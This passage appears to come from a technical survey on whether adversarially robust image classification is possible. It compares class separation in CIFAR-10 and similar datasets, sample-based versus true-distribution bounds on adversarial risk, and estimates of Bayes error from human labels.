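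f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r,

and the classifier answers with the class whose score is lowest.

Take an input x of class y. Its own score f_y(x) is 0, because x belongs to X_y. Every other score f_j(x) is at least 2, because the other classes are at least 2r away. Now the adversary moves x to x′, a distance of at most r. By the triangle inequality, the distance from an input to a fixed set can't change by more than the input has moved, so no score changes by more than 1. Therefore

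f_y(x′) ≤ 1 ≤ f_j(x′),

and y still has the lowest score. The one exception is a tie at exactly 1, which requires the adversary to use the whole budget r on an input exactly 2r from another class. For any budget below r, the classifier makes no errors at all.

In the night-and-day example without dusk, the gap between the classes is 0.2, so r is 0.1. A night picture at brightness 0.35 has a night score of 0 and a day score of 2.5. If the adversary raises its brightness to 0.45, the scores become 0.5 and 1.5, and the classifier still answers "night". The adversary can move both the darkest day picture, at 0.6, and the brightest night picture, at 0.4, to 0.5, where the two scores are equal.

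A function is locally Lipschitz with constant L if, within some radius of a point, its output changes by at most L times the distance moved. The scores above have L = 1/r, so they can change more slowly when the classes are farther apart. Neural networks also compute a score for each class and choose the class with the best score. According to the proof, a robust classifier needs only scores that change slowly around the data, not wildly irregular decision regions, which would make it of little practical interest. Yang and colleagues conclude that training methods should aim for such scores.

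Yang and colleagues also use the result to answer Tsipras and colleagues, whose constructed distribution forces a choice between accuracy and robustness. In that distribution, one feature equals the label apart from occasional flips, and each of the many other features follows a bell curve centred on m for one class and on −m for the other. Bell curves extend indefinitely in both directions, so the classes overlap and aren't r-separated for any r. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues also requires a budget of at least 2m, which is enough for the adversary to swap the averages of the two classes. Yang and colleagues argue that in image datasets, by contrast, the classes are separated and the usual budgets are too small for the adversary to cross the distance between them.

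### Training images in place of whole classes

Nobody knows the sets X_i for cats and dogs. If we use the training images instead, the construction becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. Yang and colleagues point out that the two classifiers are the same only with infinite data.

On the training images, the nearest-neighbour classifier is robust for all budgets below half the smallest distance between classes. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a neural network can implement this classifier. The network's units compute ℓ∞ distances between their inputs and stored numbers instead of weighted sums. For any dataset of n images that is r-separated in ℓ∞, such a network can reach 100 percent certified robust accuracy at budget r by memorising the images. "Certified" means that the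 robustness is proved rather than inferred from failed attacks. With L layers, K classes and d values per image, the hidden layers need at most n/(L − 1) + K + 2d units (rounding the first term up). For the CIFAR-10 training set and six layers, that is 16,154 units, which is large but not unreasonable.

Separation between classes doesn't guarantee that new images are classified correctly. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a sample can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to its own. For example, suppose a new picture of a cat is 0.45 away from the nearest training cat and 0.40 away from the nearest training dog. This is compatible with all the distances in Yang and colleagues' table, but the nearest-neighbour classifier calls the cat a dog even without an adversarial perturbation. To guarantee a correct answer at budget ε, the nearest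 training cat has to be closer than the nearest training dog by more than 2ε. The test–train distances can't show whether this condition holds, because they measure only how far a test image is from other classes.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested more directly whether standard networks can be robust on test images, by training networks with access to the test set and then attacking them with perturbations of the usual sizes. Accuracy under attack was 99.98 percent on MNIST, 99.90 percent on SVHN and 99.99 percent on CIFAR-10. A standard architecture can represent a classifier that withstands these attacks on nearly all of those images, although finding one without access to them is a separate problem.

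### What the optimists claim about the true distribution

The proof requires the supports of the classes to be separated, but the measurements cover only samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution therefore don't follow from their results. They argue that if the samples are representative of the supports, a perfectly robust classifier for the true distribution exists. Without that assumption, they say, the supports may come close to each other, but images near another class must be so rare that none turned up in the test sets. We should then still expect high robust accuracy to be possible on such test sets.

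The second version of the claim is that the true floor is small, though it may be positive. This is weaker but much easier to defend. The floor was small and positive in the example where night and day pictures become rarer towards the point where the classes touch.

The test–train distances give this version some support. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.062, or 2ε, of a training image with a different label. If the test images are independent draws from the true distribution, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.03 percent of new images would be that close, because at a higher rate the chance of seeing none in 10,000 would be below 5 percent. For SVHN, which has 26,032 test images, the corresponding figure is 0.012 percent. However, these percentages only measure closeness to images in the training set. They are not upper bounds on the true floor, because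 a new cat image could be within 2ε of a possible dog image that isn't in the training set.

### How little of the input space photographs fill

Shafahi and colleagues' inevitability theorem assumes that image classes are widely spread. Real photographs may be far less spread out, since almost every random setting of 3,072 colour values looks like static. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) formalise this observation in two theorems, using ℓ2 distance and images scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1.

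According to their first theorem, robust classification is possible only if the data are concentrated. Suppose some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ at budget ε. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a set with volume at most

C · exp(−nε),

where n is the number of values per image and C is the volume of the region in which the classifier gives that class's label. If the classes are equally common, this is true of every class, with δ multiplied by the number of classes and C replaced by the volume of the largest region.

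An image that withstands every attack of size up to ε must lie more than ε inside the region with its label, but in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, if we shrink the radius of an n-dimensional ball from 1 to 1 − ε, a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume remains. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem extends the argument to regions of any shape.

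Pal and colleagues then argue from human vision. People recognise natural images well despite small ℓ2 perturbations, so a fairly robust classifier exists, and the images are probably concentrated. If so, the inevitability theorem gives no useful bound for them. The later measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues support this argument.

Concentration alone doesn't make a robust classifier possible, because two classes could be concentrated on the same small set. The second theorem therefore adds a condition about distance. It assumes that each class k has a set S_k containing all but a share δ of its probability, and that at most a share γ of class k lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these assumptions, there is a classifier with adversarial risk of at most δ + γ. When both shares are zero, the condition reduces to classes being more than 2ε apart. Unlike r-separation,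 it allows exceptions, since a few atypical images add only a little to δ or γ.

Pal and colleagues give an example in which the classes touch, so the optimal adversarial risk is positive at every perturbation budget. On the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, they place class 1 within a distance of 0.1 of a point P, with its density rising without limit towards P, and spread class 2 evenly over the rest. The risk can still be tiny, because in high dimensions hardly any of class 2 is near P. With a hundred dimensions and a budget of 0.01, a classifier that answers 1 within 0.11 of P and 2 elsewhere protects all of class 1 and all of class 2 except the part within 0.12 of P, which is less than 10⁻⁸⁰ of that class. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous here because it depends on the highest density of class 1, which is infinite.

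In another of their examples, the classes even overlap. Each fills a very thin slab of a cube, and the two slabs cross at right angles. The lowest possible risk is then at most about 2ε, or 2 percent when the budget ε is 0.01, because only a small part of each slab is near the crossing. So the lowest possible risk on the true distribution of cats and dogs could still be small, even if some possible cats and dogs are nearly identical.

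Whether cats and dogs resemble these examples depends on δ and γ, which Pal and colleagues don't measure for the true distribution. Their appeal to human vision assumes that people still recognise the altered images, which is plausible for perturbations they can barely see but less obvious at five times the usual budget. The second theorem proves only that a robust classifier exists, and doesn't give a general method for finding one. Pal and colleagues note that it is compatible with earlier proofs that finding a robust classifier is computationally intractable for some problems.

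## The case that the zero describes the sample and not the distribution

Pydi and Jog don't expect their zero to hold for the distribution the photographs were drawn from. They call it "unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust optimal classifier" under very strong perturbations, but give no supporting calculation. Bhagoji and colleagues, however, apply their theorem directly to samples because it makes no assumptions about the distribution, and they take the result as showing whether robust classification is possible.

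A statistical objection to that step applies to any kind of data. On average, the sample floor underestimates the true floor. In high dimensions it can be zero even when no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Continuous data without an adversary

The problem is clearest when the adversary's budget is zero. Jog (2020), in *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications*, points out that if the distributions are continuous, the optimal risk on the sample is always zero in this case, however much the classes overlap.

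In the night-and-day problem with dusk, for example, every classifier gets at least a sixth of all pictures wrong. But if we measure brightness exactly, no two pictures in a sample will be equally bright, so a rule that memorises each picture's label makes no errors on the sample. The lowest possible error on the sample would still be zero if we drew a million pictures, or if both classes had the same distribution and brightness told us nothing about the label.

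Image files store colour values as whole numbers, so photographs aren't strictly continuous. But there are 256^3,072 possible images, so two different photographs will practically never match by chance.

At a positive budget the sample floor can be positive, because two points can be within 2ε of each other without coinciding. But Jog notes that neither of the 2019 papers, one of which he wrote with Pydi, examined how close the sample floor is to the true floor. It wasn't even clear that the two would converge as the sample grows.

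### Why the sample floor is too low on average

Take any classifier f that we choose before drawing the sample. Write R̂_ε(f) for its adversarial risk on the sample, the share of sample points on which the adversary can make it err. For some samples this share is higher than the true risk R_ε(f) and for others it is lower, but averaged over all possible samples it is exactly right. The sample floor is the smallest R̂_ε over all classifiers, so it can't exceed R̂_ε(f). Therefore

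E[sample floor] ≤ E[R̂_ε(f)] = R_ε(f).

This holds for every classifier f, including those whose true risk is as close as we like to the true floor, so the average sample floor is at most the true floor.

The argument is standard wherever people optimise over a sample. *Non-indexability of the Stochastic Appointment Scheduling Problem* (2017), for example, uses it for appointment times. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) explains that the bias arises because a solution chosen for a sample only has to guard against the part of the support that the sample covers. Similarly, the best classifier for a sample of cats and dogs can ignore every cat and dog outside that sample.

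A larger sample never makes the average bias worse. According to *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization*, the bias also disappears in the limit, although in experiments it often shrank slowly and could still be significant in large samples. The sample floor's bias isn't guaranteed to disappear even in the limit, because proofs of convergence need some restriction on the possible solutions and the floor allows any classifier. At a budget of zero, the sample floor for continuous data stays at zero however large the sample is.

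A positive sample floor is much stronger evidence than a zero. Replacing one image in the sample changes the size M of the largest matching by at most 1, so with n images per class it changes the sample floor by at most 1/(2n). McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the sample floor exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−4nt²). With 5,000 independent images per class, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true floor is no more than 1.2 percentage points below the sample floor. If the sample floor were 10 percent, we could be fairly sure that no classifier can get below 8.8 percent. No such inequality limits how far the true floor can be above the sample floor.

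Similarly, the closest pair in a sample gives only an upper limit on the distance between the supports, because every sampled image belongs to the support of its class. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞. If both labels are right, the supports of some two classes are at most that far apart, so the true floor for the ten-class problem is positive, though possibly tiny, at every budget above 0.106, or 27/255.

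### Two Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions

The bias can be as large as the floor. Suppose two equally common classes have centres μ and −μ in 1,000 dimensions, each at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the origin. Within each class, every coordinate is normally distributed around the centre's value with variance 1.

For an ℓ2 adversary, the true floor is Q(3 − ε) for budgets up to 3 and one half from there on, where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Pydi and Jog give the general version for two Gaussian classes with equal spread σ in every direction. If h is half the distance between the centres, the floor is

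R*_ε = Q((h − ε)/σ) for ε < h, and ½ for ε ≥ h.

The adversary can shift each class by ε straight towards the other, which leaves two Gaussians with centres 3 − ε from the origin. The Bayes error for these is Q(3 − ε), so no classifier can do better. A classifier that divides the space halfway between the centres achieves this value. Under attack, it errs only if a point lies at least 3 − ε from its own centre in the direction of the other centre, which happens with probability Q(3 − ε).

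We draw 5,000 points from each class and compute the sample floor. The difference between two points from opposite classes has variance 2 in each of the 1,000 coordinates, and the class centres are 6 apart, so the average squared distance is 2,000 + 36, which gives a typical distance of about 45. The distances have a standard deviation of about 1, so even the closest of the 25 million pairs is nearly 40 apart. The sample floor is therefore zero for budgets up to almost 20.

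| Budget ε | True floor | Sample floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0 |

At a perturbation budget of 3, no classifier can beat a coin flip on the true distribution, but the lowest achievable adversarial risk on the sample is still zero at budgets more than six times as large.

The transport cost D_ε depends on the best possible pairing of the two distributions. Every point x in the first class has a twin, x − 2μ, that is equally likely in the second class and 6 away. Pairing every point with its twin makes D_ε zero at a budget of 3. But a sample almost never contains a point's twin or anything near it. Two random points from opposite classes are within 6 of each other with probability roughly 10^−665, so we'd need about 10^332 points per class to expect one such pair.

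The discrepancy is even larger in ℓ∞ if the distance between the centres is spread evenly over all coordinates. Bhagoji and colleagues extend the Gaussian formula to other norms by letting the adversary choose the best shift within its budget. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift every coordinate by ε at once. Each coordinate of μ is 3/√1000, or 0.095, so a budget of 0.095 makes the classes identical. In a sample of the same size, the closest opposite-class pair is about 3.4 apart in ℓ∞. The optimal adversarial risk on the sample therefore stays at zero up to a budget of about 1.7, some 18 times the budget at which no classifier can do better than guessing on the distribution.

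### What happens to fresh points

Points of the same class are about as far apart as points of different classes. In the ℓ2 example, two points of the same class are typically 44.7 apart, and the closest such pair is also just under 40 apart. A new point from the first class will be about 41.5 from the nearest sample point of its own class and about 41.9 from the nearest of the other.

One classifier answers "first class" within 19 of any first-class sample point and "second class" everywhere else. It makes no errors on the sample, even when the adversary has a budget of 19. But almost no new point falls within 19 of any sample point, so the classifier assigns nearly all new points to the second class and gets half of them wrong without any attack. The nearest-neighbour classifier does better on unaltered points, because the nearest sample point is somewhat more likely to be from the right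 class. But its margin is so thin that an adversary with a budget of 1 can change most of its answers, even though the optimal adversarial risk on the true distribution at that budget is only 2.3 percent.

These 10,000 points contain enough information to find a good classifier. We can average the points of each class and divide the space halfway between the two averages. The averages are close to the true centres, and the resulting classifier's risk on fresh points is about Q(2.98 − ε). At a budget of 2 that is 16.3 percent, compared with a true floor of 15.9 percent. Bhagoji and colleagues derive the lowest risk that any learning rule can reach from a given number of examples when the centre μ is random, and their formula gives practically the same figure for a problem of this size. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) proves a related result for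 adversarial training, which fits a classifier to attacked versions of the sample points. For two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 adversary, the classifier's test error approaches the true floor as the number of examples per dimension grows, provided the budgets are small enough for the classes to remain distinguishable.

The lowest adversarial risk on the sample does not reliably estimate the lowest risk on the distribution here, because the minimum is taken over every possible classifier, including those that memorise the sample. Restricting the search to classifiers with flat boundaries removes most of the bias, but classifiers outside that group could then have a lower risk than the minimum found.

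### The same comparison for photographs

Based on this example, we can check an image dataset by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest image of its own class and to the nearest image of any other class. If the two distances are about the same, most of the separation between classes is just the typical distance between points in a high-dimensional space. If images are much closer to their own class, a sample floor of zero is better evidence of separation.

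Yang and colleagues' experiment with random labels on CIFAR-10 comes close to this comparison. With random labels, the images labelled differently from a given image are a random nine-tenths of the dataset, which includes most of its own class, while with the original labels they include none of that class. The average ℓ∞ distance to the nearest image with another label was only 0.003 higher with the original labels, which is less than one colour step. A typical CIFAR-10 image is therefore hardly any closer to its own class than to the others, at least in this norm.

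CIFAR-10 differs from the Gaussian example in its closest pairs, because some of its same-class images are unusually similar. In the Gaussian example, the closest pairs are almost equally far apart within and between classes (39.5 and 39.8). Photographs therefore have more structure than a Gaussian cloud, but these distances show it only for a few pairs.

*Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) proposes an index that compares the distances between points in the same class with the distances between points in different classes. The index is close to zero when both classes have the same distribution. It was about 0.0058 with 1,000 points per class and about 0.003 with 2,000. One of the paper's examples splits 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes in half and treats the halves as two classes.

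Two random halves of one class would also make a good control for the sample floor. Their true floor is one half at every budget, because both halves have the same distribution, but their sample floor is zero for every budget below half the smallest distance between them. At any budget where the control gives zero, a zero for cats and dogs isn't evidence that the classes are separated. The randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training set is a control of this kind for all ten classes, and its sample floor is zero for budgets up to almost 16/255.

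### How many images the sample floor needs

At a positive budget, the sample floor does converge to the true floor for a large family of distributions. Jog assumes that we can generate each class by drawing a point from some bounded distribution and then adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The two Gaussian classes fit this description, since each is a single point plus noise. Let d be the number of dimensions, which must be at least 3. For any accuracy t and any error probability δ, Jog proves that the value of D_ε on the sample is within t of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of points per class is of order

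(C / min(σ, 2ε/3))^d · log(1/δ) / t^(2d),

where C depends only on d. The floor equals ½(1 − D_ε), so its error is half as large.

The proof connects the true classes through the sample. We can pair a possible cat with a sampled cat, that cat with a sampled dog, and that dog with a possible dog. If the first and last steps cover at most 2η each and the middle step at most 2ε, the possible cat and the possible dog are at most 2ε + 4η apart. So

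D_{ε+2η}(true) ≤ D_ε(sample) + D_η(cats, sampled cats) + D_η(dogs, sampled dogs).

A chain in the other direction gives a matching lower bound for the true value at budget ε − 2η. The last two terms become small once the sample fills each class so densely that nearly every possible image is close to a sampled one. This takes so many points because the number needed to fill a region to a given density grows exponentially with the dimension.

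It remains to show that D_ε hardly changes when the budget changes slightly. It could jump if a thin layer at a critical distance from the other class held a lot of probability. The added noise prevents this, and Jog's main theorem, which bounds the surface area of unions of balls, limits how much probability such a layer can hold.

For images with 3,072 values and an accuracy of 0.1, the factor 1/t^(2d) alone is 10^6,144. In Jog's proof, C also grows exponentially with the dimension, and he leaves open whether this growth is necessary. The required number of points goes to infinity as the budget goes to zero, as we'd expect from the case without an adversary.

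Jog's number is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and a few thousand images may be enough for some distributions. The Gaussian example, however, meets all his assumptions and shows that the need for extremely large samples isn't just an artefact of the proof.

Jog suggests adding noise to the images so that they satisfy his assumption. The sample floor then converges to the floor for noisy images, which is at least as high as the floor for the originals. This is because adding the same noise to both images in a pair doesn't change the distance between them, so noise can't increase D_ε. A low floor for slightly noisy cats and dogs would therefore be good evidence for the optimists, if anyone could collect enough images to establish it.

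In a related calculation for CIFAR-10, Pydi and Jog replaced every image with a Gaussian cloud, paired the clouds as the original images had been paired, and applied the Gaussian formula to each pair. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the sample floor is zero, but the floor for the clouds is at least 0.25 when σ is half the mean distance between images of the two classes.

For two clouds whose centres are 2σ apart, the formula gives Q(1 − ε/σ), which equals 0.25 at a budget of 3 only if σ is about 9. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the photographs unrecognisable. Even with no adversary, the formula gives an error of 16 percent. The 0.25 is also a lower bound on a quantity at least as high as the floor for real photographs, so it doesn't bound that floor in either direction. The calculation does show how much the result depends on assumptions about the space between the sampled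 images.

### Results for a graded adversary

The most recent results on this question, from September 2026, concern a somewhat different adversary. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) replace the fixed budget with a penalty. The adversary may move an input any distance r, but the risk is the loss the move causes minus a penalty such as (r/ε)^p, with p greater than 1. As p grows, the penalty approaches zero for moves shorter than ε and becomes prohibitively large for longer ones, so the usual fixed budget is the limiting case. Kim and Kwon's statistical theorems don't cover this case, which is the one behind the zero for CIFAR-10.

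In one example, three equally likely points in the plane, each from a different class, lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The adversary has a budget of 1 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes in the two coordinates. It can move all three points to the origin, so the optimal adversarial risk is 2/3. If the third point is slightly farther from the origin, the adversary can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the risk falls to 1/3. Since an arbitrarily small change in the data can halve the risk, a sample that closely resembles the true distribution may still have a very different optimal risk.

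Kim and Kwon remark that the optimal risk is upper semicontinuous, even with a fixed budget. So as samples approach the true distribution, their optimal risk can stay below that of the distribution but can't settle above it.

For the graded adversary, Kim and Kwon prove that the sample floor varies around its average in a bell curve with a width of order 1/√n, if a certain dual problem has a unique solution. For two classes, they show that the solution is unique if both classes have densities and connected supports and the best attack leaves some of the data unchanged. They describe this theorem as only partially satisfactory because the average sample floor may differ from the true floor, so a narrow confidence interval based on the theorem could miss the true value. The Gaussian example with a fixed budget of 3 is an extreme case, since practically every sample gives a floor of exactly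 zero while the true floor is one half.

Kim and Kwon also prove a theorem centred on the true value, but only after adding noise to both the sample and the true distribution. The theorem therefore concerns the risk on noisy images, as Jog's result does when we add the noise ourselves.

Another of their theorems bounds how much the risk of the sample-optimal classifier exceeds the lowest possible risk on the true distribution. In three or more dimensions, the average excess is at most a constant times n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, so increasing the sample ten-thousandfold lowers the bound by 0.3 percent, and halving the bound would take about 10^925 times as many images.

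A version of the result for bounded data replaces the number of coordinates with roughly the dimension of the data themselves. This is more encouraging for photographs, which occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. But even if they had just 20 effective dimensions, halving the main term would take about a million times as many images.

### What held-out images can bound

At the usual perturbation budget ε, no CIFAR-10 test image is within 2ε of a training image with a different label, so we can be confident that fewer than 0.03 percent of new images are. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension.

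The Gaussian classes would also pass this test. If we draw 10,000 fresh points, none will be within 6 of an opposite-class sample point, and we can correctly conclude that fewer than 0.03 percent of all points are that close to the sample. But the true floor at a budget of 3 is still 50 percent, because the adversary can confuse a fresh point with its twin whether or not that twin is in the sample.

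The test also can't show how far apart the supports are, since the closest possible inputs may be very rare. Suppose one cat in a million could be mistaken for a dog after a small perturbation. A test set of 10,000 images, even if all of them were cats, would have about a 1 percent chance of containing such a cat. The comparison would then reveal it only if a similar dog were in the training set.

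The true floor can't be higher than the adversarial risk of any classifier, so to bound it from above we need to measure a particular classifier's risk on fresh images. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, we can count the test images whose nearest training image of another class is more than 2ε farther away than the nearest one of their own class. These images are safe from the adversary, so the share of the remaining images, plus an allowance for sampling error, is an upper bound on the true floor. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the nearest image of another class would have to be more than 16 colour steps farther away. Leaving out an image's own class changes the nearest distance by less than one step on average, so this bound would probably be too weak to be useful.

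Other classifiers can give better bounds. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) show how to bound the adversarial risk of certain trained models without a separate test set or any knowledge of the distribution. They calculate the bounds from a property of the training data that they call adversarial complexity, first for models that predict a number and then for a broader family. Any such upper bound on a classifier's adversarial risk is also an upper bound on the optimal adversarial risk for the true distribution.

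For CIFAR-10, attacks give a rougher estimate. If they found nearly all the errors of the network that ranked first in March 2021, the optimal adversarial risk on the true ten-class distribution is at most about one third for perturbations of up to 8/255. The optimal risk of zero on the sample doesn't show where between zero and one third the true value lies.

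## Whether the true classes overlap or nearly touch

The true floor on adversarial risk for CIFAR-10 depends on whether the true classes overlap or nearly touch, and on how common images near the border are. Four kinds of evidence bear on this: images that people can't label with certainty, estimates of how densely images fill the space, calculations with noisy images, and theorems about high-dimensional geometry.

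### Pictures with more than one possible label

Some pictures don't contain enough information to settle their label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, print a photograph that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. If such a picture is a cat 70 percent of the time it occurs and a dog the rest of the time, the best possible answer is "cat", and it is wrong in 30 percent of cases. The Bayes error is the average of these unavoidable errors over all pictures,

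R*_0 = E[ 1 − max_k p(k | x) ],

where p(k | x) is the probability that picture x has label k.

The optimal adversarial risk is never below the Bayes error. Because there are only finitely many possible image files, a single picture that can occur with either label makes both positive. The true optimal risk for cats and dogs is therefore probably not exactly zero, though it may be too small to matter.

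Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10H, the companion dataset in which people labelled the shrunken images. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. Each participant sorted 200 images into the ten classes, and the researchers dropped 14 of the 2,571 participants for failing checks with obvious images. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because many of its images are close to the boundary between two categories and its low resolution makes people disagree. People make so few errors on high-resolution photographs of clearly distinct objects that a small number of judgments per image would reveal little.

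In their reply to Yang and colleagues, Zhang and Sun argue that taking and compressing a photograph always loses information, so some Bayes error is inevitable even if datasets look well separated. They point out that more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H have no unanimous label.

That figure is less damaging than it sounds, because with about 50 judgments per image, one careless click is enough to break unanimity. If every image were clear and each participant clicked the wrong label 1 percent of the time, about 39 percent of the images would have at least one dissenting vote. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives each image a score that rises as people's judgments depart from the original label. More than 80 percent of the test images score below 0.1, so for most of them the original label describes people's judgments well.

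### How large is the Bayes error?

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes a simple way to estimate the Bayes error for two classes. If η is the share of annotators who choose the first class for an image, the estimate is the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all images. The method doesn't use the pixels, so it avoids the difficulties of high-dimensional space. Based on such estimates, the paper suggests that the best networks may have reached or nearly reached the Bayes error on some benchmarks.

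One of these networks, a Vision Transformer, misclassifies 0.05 percent of the 10,000 test images in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that separates animals from vehicles. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* reports a higher Bayes error, estimated from the annotators' labels in CIFAR-10H. No classifier can have a lower error rate than the true Bayes error except by luck in the choice of test images, so the estimate must be too high because of a problem with those labels.

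Having only about 50 judgments per image can't explain the excess, because the same paper proves that a limited number of judgments makes the estimate too low on average, by at most 0.28 percentage points here. A more likely explanation is that the participants saw only the shrunken pictures. Careless clicks also raise the estimate. If participants clicked wrongly 1 percent of the time, the estimate for all ten classes would be about 1 percent even if no picture were ambiguous.

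The paper corrects the annotators' judgments using the original labels. It sorts the images by the share of annotators who chose "animal", then replaces these shares with probabilities that never decrease along the list and fit the original labels as closely as possible. If the annotators ranked the images correctly, the resulting estimate converges to the true Bayes error, even if they were too unsure throughout. For CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates are much lower and more plausible.

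These estimates are still imprecise. Their guaranteed margin of error is an unspecified constant times n^(−1/3), which is about 0.05 for n = 10,000 images. That is far too coarse for a quantity that may be below 0.001. The result also depends on the correction method. A method that assigns every image a probability of one half would be correct on average for two equally common classes, but it would give a Bayes error of 50 percent even if the classes never overlapped.

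The Vision Transformer's test results give a better upper limit on the Bayes error. The model made five errors on 10,000 test images. If those images played no part in its training or selection, the Bayes error for animals and vehicles is at most about 0.11 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Cats and dogs are harder to tell apart, so their Bayes error may be higher.

However, a tiny Bayes error doesn't guarantee a small floor when there is an adversary. In the example with two Gaussian classes, the Bayes error was about 0.1 percent, but the floor reached 16 percent at a budget of 2. An adversary can also exploit clear pictures that are close to ambiguous ones. When the night and day pictures include dusk, a budget of 0.05 raises the floor from one sixth to one quarter. To estimate the floor from ambiguous pictures, we would need to know how many clear pictures lie near them, which we can't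 learn from annotators' votes.

### Wrong labels and duplicates

Labelling mistakes also raise the Bayes error, but they do not change the distances between cats and dogs. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* gives the example of two classes with disjoint supports in which each label is flipped with probability ν. For ν below one half, the Bayes error is ν, however far apart the supports are. If one label in a thousand is flipped this way, no classifier can be expected to agree with the recorded labels more than 99.9 percent of the time.

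Whether these mistakes count depends on whether we mean the distribution of recorded labels or of correct labels. Yang and colleagues were asking about the correct labels when they removed three examples from SVHN. Those labels are more interesting if we want to know whether digits look different enough to classify robustly. But a network's accuracy is measured against the recorded labels, so a positive minimum risk under those labels limits the accuracy it can reach.

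A sample gives very little information about such mistakes. The contradiction in SVHN was visible only because the same picture appeared twice. If every picture appears once, with one label, each estimated η is 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is zero whatever the true Bayes error is.

### Zhang and Sun's limit on certified accuracy

Besides the Bayes error, Zhang and Sun calculate a limit on robust accuracy. They wanted to explain the slow progress in certified training, which trains networks so that their robustness can be proved. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.89 percent in 2017 to only 62.84 percent in 2023. They conclude that no classifier can exceed 67.49 percent for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. If this is right, the optimal adversarial risk on the true distribution is at least 32.5 percent even for that small budget.

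The derivation starts from the idea that a robust classifier must give an input's label to all of its neighbours. Zhang and Sun therefore spread each input's probability evenly over the ball of radius ε around it. This convolves the distribution with a function v that is constant inside the ball and zero outside.

They then prove that spreading never lowers the Bayes error. After spreading, a classifier must give a single label to all the probability that has arrived at a point from different inputs, whereas before it could choose the best label for each of those inputs separately. In Moons, a two-dimensional test problem whose density is known exactly, spreading with a budget of 0.15 raises the Bayes error from 8.54 to 9.24 percent.

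The Bayes error after moving each input to a random point within ε is a lower bound on the floor, because the adversary can use this strategy and the floor is the largest Bayes error the adversary can create. For Moons, the floor is therefore at least 9.24 percent.

Zhang and Sun's final formula adds a step. After spreading the distribution once, they give each point its most likely label, and then spread these labels over another distance of ε. Wherever labels from different classes now meet, they count all the probability as error. Elsewhere, they count only the Bayes error of the distribution after the first spreading. For Moons, this gives a minimum error of 14.28 percent.

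The second spreading makes the bound too high in some cases. We can see this with night pictures between 0 and 0.4, day pictures between 0.6 and 1, and a budget of 0.08:

1. The first spreading extends the night class up to 0.48 and the day class down to 0.52. The classes are still separate.
2. The second spreading extends the labels by another 0.08, so "night" reaches 0.56 and "day" reaches 0.44. The labels overlap between 0.44 and 0.56.
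3. After the first spreading, 1.25 percent of each class's probability lies in this overlap, so the formula gives an error of 1.25 percent.

But the true floor is zero, because the budget is less than half the gap between the classes. In effect, the formula moves every input twice, first at random and then adversarially, so it can include inputs that an adversary with a budget of ε cannot reach.

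Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition of robustness, under which a classifier must be correct on every input that could occur near the original one, judged by that input's own label. No classifier can be robust in this sense at a picture with two possible labels, because it must be wrong for one of them. The unavoidable error is therefore at least the share of such pictures, however unlikely the second label is. Ambiguity raises the error far more under this definition than under the usual one. A picture that is a dog only 1 percent of the time adds its full probability to this unavoidable error, but only 1 percent of that probability to the Bayes error.

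### Has the limit already been passed?

The certified results of up to 62.84 percent are compatible with Zhang and Sun's limit of 67.49 percent, but this is a weak test. The limit is supposed to apply to any classifier's true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy can understate that because a verification method can fail to prove that a network is robust at an input even when it is. The true value lies between the network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

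A better test is the network that ranked first in March 2021, three years before the limit appeared. It classified 92.23 percent of unaltered test images correctly, and 66.56 percent under attack at 8/255. Its accuracy under the same attacks at 2/255 must lie between these two figures. To stay within the limit, it would have to lose almost 25 percentage points between 0 and 2/255, but less than one point between 2/255 and 8/255. A straight line between the two figures gives about 86 percent at 2/255.

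Accuracy under attack can overstate robustness, so this doesn't strictly refute the limit. But if the limit were correct, close to a fifth of the test images would probably have adversarial examples within 2/255 that strong attacks fail to find. It is much more likely that the limit is wrong.

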